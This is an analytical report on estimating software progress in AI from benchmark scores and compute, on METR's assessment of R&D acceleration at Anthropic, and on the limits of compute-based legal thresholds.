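Outsiders could see software's contribution more clearly if hardware growth slowed. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly after 2028. If that happens and its models keep improving at the old rate or faster, the usual explanation of bigger clusters would no longer fit. Outsiders can't make this comparison while spending keeps multiplying every year.

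## Can software progress be inferred from public test scores?

Total spending does not show how much of a developer's progress comes from software, but anyone can test a model once it is released. In a standard method, researchers use test scores to measure a model's capability, subtract the part explained by its training compute, and call the remainder software progress. However, outsiders have to guess the training compute of most leading models.

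### Subtracting the compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which produced the sixfold estimate used earlier, describes every model with one equation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's capability score, and F is its training compute in operations. The score rises by k each time compute grows 2.7-fold, and b is the part of the score that compute doesn't explain.

The researchers first estimated k from three families of Meta's models: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Models in a family share algorithms and data but differ in compute, so they have the same b, and the slope of their scores against compute gives k. Across the three families, k averaged 0.168. The researchers then used this value to solve for b in other models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from hardware, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The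 frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 a year, so software accounted for a little over half of the progress.

We can apply the equation to GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months later. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The table shows the yearly software gain for three guesses about GPT-5's compute, using the average k and the k values from two of the families.

| GPT-5's training compute, compared with GPT-4's | k = 0.20 (Llama 2) | k = 0.168 (average) | k = 0.12 (Llama 3.1) |
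|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.9x | 14x | 38x |
| 10 times | 3.4x | 5.2x | 15x |
| 100 times | 1.3x | 2.0x | 5.6x |

Every cell uses the same scores, but the estimates range from almost no software progress to 38x a year. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 value least because it implies much faster progress than earlier studies found, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that k is the same at every scale, which would be wrong if software gains grow with the size of the run.

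### When the compute figure is wrong

Suppose matching a new model's score with an earlier year's methods would have taken 10^28 operations. Outsiders believe the model used 10^27, so they conclude that its software is 10 times as efficient as the old methods. If it used 10^26, the true factor is 100. Their tenfold overestimate of its compute led them to underestimate its algorithmic efficiency by the same factor.

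Estimates of the yearly rate of software progress are less sensitive to errors in estimated compute, because they compare models with one another. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute tenfold, the errors cancel. The estimated rate is wrong when the errors change over time. If outsiders correctly estimate the compute of a model from two years ago but overestimate that of today's model tenfold, a measured gain of 6x a year corresponds to a true gain of about 19x a year.

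Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which showed that outsiders had made errors of this kind. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

A comment by Vladimir Nesov under the post by backslashN shows how such an overestimate can arise. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He based this partly on prices, since one can estimate how large a model might be from its price, a plausible profit margin and how fully the chips serving it are used. After the disclosure, he guessed that the models were about a third smaller and that the chips serving them were less busy. He also halved the number of training chips and assumed a number format that runs at half the speed. These last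 two changes reduce his estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the original. Anyone who had relied on the original figure would have underestimated the efficiency of the software behind these models by a factor of four.

The disclosure isn't enough to correct the yearly rate, because it gives only an upper limit on the compute of most models, not individual figures, and doesn't cover earlier years. If outsiders had also overestimated the compute of the 2024 Claude models by the same factor, the rate wouldn't change.

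Nesov cautions that "most" may leave out the largest models. Of the seven Claude models that Epoch AI lists for January to mid-August 2026, six could be below 10^26 while Fable 5, which has the highest score, is above it. But Fable 5 is the only one of the seven that set an overall record on Epoch AI's index, so if Anthropic judged the frontier the same way, Fable 5 may be among the models below 10^26. Anthropic may have had other tests in mind, or models it released later in the year.

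### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ twentyfold, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining methods from 2012 to 2023 | 3x | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models at each date | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| The same paper | The models with the highest b at each date | 9x | 3x to 40x |
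| Scher (2025), median | The compute needed to reach a level that an earlier model had already reached, from 2023 to 2025 | 16x | |
| The same analysis, weighted mean | The same | 60x | |

The threefold figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes pretraining and its data end in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The sixfold estimate is based on finished models' test scores, so it includes the effects of post-training.

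The last two rows come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher chose several capability levels and, for each one, found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. At 16x a year, the requirement halves about every three months, and at 60x, about every two months.

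Matching an existing model's capabilities is easier than reaching them first. A developer that trains a small model today can use outputs from larger models, published methods and cleaner data that the first developer to reach that level didn't have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded models trained on the outputs of larger ones because their own training compute understates what went into them. Estimates of catch-up and of frontier progress can therefore differ and both be right. A regulator who wants to know when a small company could match today's best model needs the catch-up rate, but that rate overstates how fast software is advancing the frontier.

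A few inefficient models may also inflate the catch-up rate. The first model to reach a capability level is the most efficient one so far, so it is always included in the trend line, however wasteful its training was. Suppose it used 10^25 operations when a careful developer would have needed 2 × 10^24. A year later, another model reaches the same level with 5 × 10^23. The line shows a 20x gain, but methods improved only 4x, and the rest came from eliminating the first developer's waste. The gap between the median and the weighted mean is also consistent with this inflation, because some capability levels have much steeper lines than others and the author set the weights by judgment.

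The early part of the lines is also weak because some older models' scores were estimates instead of independent test results, and the data did not clearly label which ones. MIRI's more cautious forecast for the following year is about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

### How a capability index works

All recent estimates depend on a capability index, a single score that combines many tests. An individual test is useful only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score close to 100%, and leading models go from one extreme to the other within a year or two.

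Epoch AI compares the solution to chess ratings, which can rank both players and puzzles on one scale. Every model gets a capability, C, and every test gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted 179 models and 38 tests to 1,324 scores. The fit used no information about dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

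The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now works in nearly the same way, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply within a band of about 13 points, while WeirdML separates them less clearly but covers about 35 points. An index needs both kinds of test, and it continually needs new, harder ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range carry little information. The supply of good tests is a growing problem, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities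 that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The index agrees well with METR's separate measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete, predicting them with an R² of 0.85. But for recent models, its 90% interval is typically about three points either way, and scores shift when Epoch AI adds data or changes its method. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one version of the index and slightly behind in a later one.

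A general index also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test of identifying places from pictures, than their overall capability predicted. If a developer's models improved quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else, a general index would show only part of the change.

### How soon would an acceleration show?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested whether an index could give early warning of a sudden speed-up. The researchers simulated histories of AI in which capability rises in a straight line until some year, then rises two, four or eight times as fast. They generated noisy test scores from these histories and fitted the index without using the true capabilities. Then they fitted two straight lines to the best models' index values, with the meeting point chosen by computer, and declared an acceleration if the second line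 was steep enough compared with the first.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. It did not detect faster accelerations much sooner. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase, from the lowest level tested to the highest, made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did, which matters because a breakthrough inside one company would at first affect only that company's models.

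The method also raised many false alarms. In histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. The researchers recommend it for flagging cases for further investigation. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be gradual, while the test assumed a single sharp bend.

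A gradual acceleration would be much harder to see. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI companies gain from their own tools, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress. The ECI frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a 1.2x speed-up would add 2.8 points in a year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A doubling of the pace would add the same amount in less than three months, which fits the simulations.

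### The speed-up of 2024

The public record shows one clear acceleration. The Rosetta Stone paper applied its method to real scores and found a bend in April 2024, with its capability index rising by 0.352 a year before and 0.689 a year after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the paper's 2x threshold, so its method would not have flagged the change. The paper appeared 20 months after the bend, but the index did not exist in 2024, and a monitor running today would be quicker. Even so, a forecaster who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low over the following year.

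The speed-up mentioned earlier raised the ECI's growth from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up, by 40%, but the estimated date of that change was October 2024, half a year later than the ECI's.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, using four measures: the ECI, METR's task length, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To avoid favouring curves that only fit past data, they fitted each one to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated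 the process.

A single straight line fit the first three measures badly. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A method that allows only a bend has to start bending early to fit a jump, which may explain why the earlier method put the bend in April, although OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September.

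WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's rules could be the reason, since models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools, which is not what recent reinforcement learning has trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could have gone undetected. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. The speed-up in those subjects is well established, but progress may have continued at the old pace in tasks that are hard to grade, and AI research includes many tasks of both kinds.

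### One slope, several causes

In the Rosetta Stone equation, capability rises with compute and with b, the software term, and the slope of the frontier is the sum of their contributions. That slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 in 2024, as it would if effective compute had begun to grow 7.4 times as fast each year as before. The scores fit equally well whether that factor came from training compute, software or both.

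Other evidence can rule out the extreme explanations. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year, its growth would have had to jump to about thirtyfold a year to cause the whole change. That is hard to reconcile with compute spending, which grows three- or fourfold a year, so software probably played a large part in 2024. Public data can't support a much stronger conclusion, and they support this one only because the change was so large.

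Knowing that the cause was software doesn't tell us what kind. Epoch AI notes that models began to produce reasoning text and use more compute for each answer in the same few months that developers turned to reinforcement learning. Two DeepSeek models show how large the combined effect could be. DeepSeek-V3 came out on 26 December 2024 with an ECI of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning, followed on 20 January 2025 with 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points in 25 days equals nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate. Some of it comes from R1's longer answers, which require extra compute each time someone uses the model. The remainder method counts this part of the gain as software because it subtracts only training compute.

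The speed-up also was not a sign of automated research, because Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. The clearest acceleration on record therefore came from people who found a better way to train models. An identical acceleration in the future could mean either that agents had taken over the research or that people had found another such method.

A bend can also come partly from the scale. The statistical model determines how far apart two ECI scores lie, so the step from 150 to 160 may not be as large as the step from 130 to 140. Two indices can also bend together because they use the same kinds of tests. If so, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

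Anthropic's recent scores don't clearly show whether its progress has sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 that November, and Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The pace was 11 points a year over the first interval and 23 over the second, so it seems to have doubled. But if the second interval ends at Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5, the pace is 15 points a year. Even with Fable 5 as the endpoint, the uncertainty in its score and Opus 4.5's allows a pace anywhere from about 12 to 33 points a year.

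Even if the doubling is real, outsiders can't tell from the scores of Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 whether it came from a larger training run or a large advance in methods. Nesov's guesses put the Opus 4 models at about 7.5 × 10^25 operations and allow 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, so a fourfold increase would add 9 points, most of the 12.5-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. If Fable 5 instead used no more compute than the Opus models, as the disclosure allows, software would account for all 12.5 points.

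More data may not end the disagreement about causes. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal figures, attributed 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute. Test scores can't help settle this. Compute used for experiments is not part of any model's training compute, so the remainder method counts whatever those experiments discover as software progress, even if a larger cluster made the discovery possible.

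### Scores arrive only with released models

The rate at which the best public scores improve has not changed a second time so far. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, those scores had risen by a steady 14 points a year for two years, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This counts against a large acceleration in the models that companies had released by then, but it is little evidence about the models they were using internally.

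By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, but the record in those data was still Fable 5's 162.5, from 9 June. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both come out with slightly lower scores. Two months without a record is well within the normal variation, but someone who watched only the index might have suspected a slowdown. Anthropic, however, had trained a stronger line of models that it did not release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three internal models on the company's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early December, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

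The public learned of these models only because Anthropic published a chart. Even a release might not have revealed their full scores, since a company can offer a smaller or more restricted version instead of its best model.

The two or three months in the Rosetta Stone simulations understate the true delay because they are counted from when better models begin to appear, not from when research speeds up. A developer first has to put the new methods into a training run, which takes about three months, and then test the model before release. Even with a prompt release, the public would probably need at least half a year to detect a doubling in the pace of research. If the doubling carried over fully into capability, the developer would by then have gained 7 points more than on the old trend, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months apart.

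## What did evaluators inside Anthropic see that outsiders could not?

Anyone relying on public scores would need about half a year to notice that a developer's research pace had doubled, and still couldn't identify the cause. In 2026, evaluators from the nonprofit METR looked for both acceleration and its cause from inside Anthropic. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November.

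### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also offered metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

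One of the most useful details evaluators saw was the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date a model from that day. Models that the company never released could then go on the same timeline as the released ones.

METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

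### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

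That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and choices in the analysis can matter more. The index depends on an assumption about how widely tasks vary in difficulty. With other assumptions, METR got factors from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this could mean Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

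The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points would give an acceleration factor of only 1.45. But METR notes that the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if automation is closer than it seems.

Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other work. Deciding which experiment to run next, for instance, is a large part of research but is hard to grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

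### What an outsider could have calculated

| Result | Could an outsider have found it? | What access added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores have risen faster since late 2025 | Yes, from the public ECI | More data points |
| Factor of 1.9 on AECI | Only roughly | Scores and dates of unreleased models |
| Factor of 1.4 with all developers' models | Only roughly | Scores and dates of Anthropic's unreleased models |
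| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | No | Training compute figures |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | No | Interviews and evidence that Anthropic redacted |

Outsiders could see the change of pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that the slope of Anthropic's ordinary ECI scores roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's slope had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. So nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

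Public scores are also compatible with a single jump rather than a faster pace. After a single jump, later models would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, say six points, whereas a faster pace would keep widening the gap. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone allowed an argument for a jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9.

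The internal scores don't rule out a mixture of a one-time jump and a faster trend. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched METR's chart quite well. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. This matters for forecasts because a pace that is still increasing will produce much more progress next year than one that doubled once and stayed there.

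METR's most confident finding about causes concerns training compute. If it grew no faster after October 2025 than before, something else must have made the line steeper. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the training compute figures for successive models.

The finding does not cover the chips researchers use for experiments, so it does not refute Tadepalli's objection that a growing supply of experiment compute explains much of the acceleration.

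METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. If we simply divide up the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 factor, AI contributed about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. The 80% share applies to October 2026, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

This allows for a compromise with nostalgebraist's view. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may since have become the main reason it continues. Testing that would require knowing why the pace stayed high after the first gains, but Anthropic redacted the reasons METR gave for its answer.

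AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

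Anthropic says the redactions protect confidential details that could help rival developers speed up their own work. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is strongest for methods, since a rival could copy a new training technique from a short description. An estimate of total algorithmic progress reveals less, although rivals might still learn from it that a large gain is available and worth looking for.

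Readers can check some of METR's reasoning about the AECI scores, but not the rest of its case. The published analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's judgement that the true figure is near 2 draws partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI are also missing. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, which is one of METR's most important.

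METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". There are reasons to give that judgement weight, since METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected a finding. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled what caused the speed-up. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

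On 15 October, while the assessment was still going on, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish commercially sensitive facts such as compute and training information, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require certain redactions.

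Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's result on causes is weakest on repeatability, because another group would need the same access to try to reproduce the 80% figure.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, covering February to July. It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

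In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was therefore accurate on the central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

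The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

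In Anthropic's defence, an indicator of 1.97 does not measure overall progress, and the company had reasons to think its estimate was too high. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures. But that uncertainty is a good reason not to tell the public that the factor is on one side of 2 when the private text allows for both.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with publishing a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The previous report, from February, had already relied substantially on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

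### Inferring research speed from lines of code

Before METR's evaluators arrived, outsiders tried to estimate the acceleration from the few figures that Anthropic published. One of these figures was that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used that figure to estimate how much more research a person at Anthropic now produces. The views were his own, and some of his colleagues disagreed. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

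researcher output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5 = √8 × 1 ≈ 2.8

The square root is based on the assumption that coding and other work can substitute for each other moderately well. Kwa found that this assumption hardly affects the result, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. If the two substitute poorly, researchers move most of their time from coding to other work, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. Researcher output then comes to 2.75 times the old level. If the two substitute easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so each hour needs to be only about 4 times as productive, and researcher output comes to 3.07 times the old level.

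The larger problem is that today's code may be worth less per line. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate. If the same applies at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate then falls to between 1.8 and 2.1, after also accounting for AI helping less with the most important code.

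Some of the new code may also have little value, because people now build things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong said their product development team could test more ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before.

Kwa's central estimate of the help that coding agents give researchers was about 2.5. He left out help with reading, planning and analysis, and including it would raise the figure.

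### Asking the staff

Anthropic also asked its employees directly, and in March 2026 they reported a fourfold productivity gain. The figure met with scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its writer would radically shorten their forecasts if they believed it. The writer would put more trust in a survey of employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample.

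Power users at Anthropic had earlier reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x from Claude Opus 4.5. A commenter in *wunan's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubted these numbers because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of those developers were new to AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, who may not make the same error.

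The wording of the question can change the answer considerably. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median was 3x for how much faster AI made their work, but the medians for the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. Speed probably gives the higher number because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise skip. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made the same objection to asking what fraction of the work AI does, since AI changes which work a company takes on.

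Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little information about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

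In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### From faster coding to better models

The factors of 8, 4 and 1.9 for Anthropic are consistent because they describe different things: faster coding, faster research and faster model improvement. The gain shrinks at each step from coding to research to better models because each activity is only one of several inputs to the next.

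Kwa's estimate can serve as an example. Eight times the code gave about 2.8 times the research labour. To turn labour into the pace of research, he used a formula in which labour counts for slightly more than compute, and got 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Suppose now that software and training compute each supply half of the models' improvement, and that only the software half speeds up:

model improvement = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4

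An eightfold increase in code would then make the models improve only 1.4 times as fast.

Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's conclusion that models were improving twice as fast. With the same equal split, software progress would have to be three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If research output grows with the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

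| Quantity | Forward from code output, mid-2026 | Back from METR's finding, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8x | |
| Research labour | 2.8x | 4x to 9x |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8x | 2x to 3x |
| Pace of model improvement | 1.4x | 2x |

The two columns don't have to agree. Kwa counted only help with coding, and Anthropic's code output was rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Researchers also had better internal models by October. But the difference could equally mean that METR's figure is too high, or that more of the acceleration came from causes other than AI.

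Cotra thinks the necessary labour gain may by now be about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. This is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either number. Without the loss of easy ideas, a 12x labour gain would make models improve about 2.2 times as fast. If the staff had overestimated their gain by a factor of two, models would still improve 1.7 times as fast. METR's 1.9 lies between these figures, so even a large error in the polls would be hard to detect from the AECI scores.

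Outsiders had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and before seeing the data, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

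## Which disclosures would make software progress visible?

Anthropic showed METR internal figures, so METR learned more about the company's acceleration than outsiders could, but readers had to trust METR's conclusions. Developers could instead publish certain figures regularly. Current laws mostly depend on one figure, training compute, which becomes a worse guide to capability every year as software improves.

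### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this brings extra duties. The count covers what developers do before release to make the model more capable, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher. According to National Law Review, it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

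Neither count includes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, so a scaffold that uses 80 times as much inference can make a model far more capable without changing its legal status. The computation used by agents searching for a better training method doesn't add to the total either.

Efficiency gains can also bring a model under the thresholds. At the sixfold yearly gain used earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take well under California's threshold in a year. In two years it would take 2.8 × 10^24, which is below Europe's. Legislators could keep lowering the thresholds, but the rules would soon cover many more companies, because smaller runs are much less expensive. At the prices used earlier for the Chinese developers, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million and one of 2.8 × 10^24 about $6 million.

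Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that these laws assume larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which has not happened, but he was right that developers would rely more on reasoning at inference time. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds the problem of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If the large model took 10^26 operations to train and the small one 10^24, counting only the small model's training leaves out most of the compute used to produce it.

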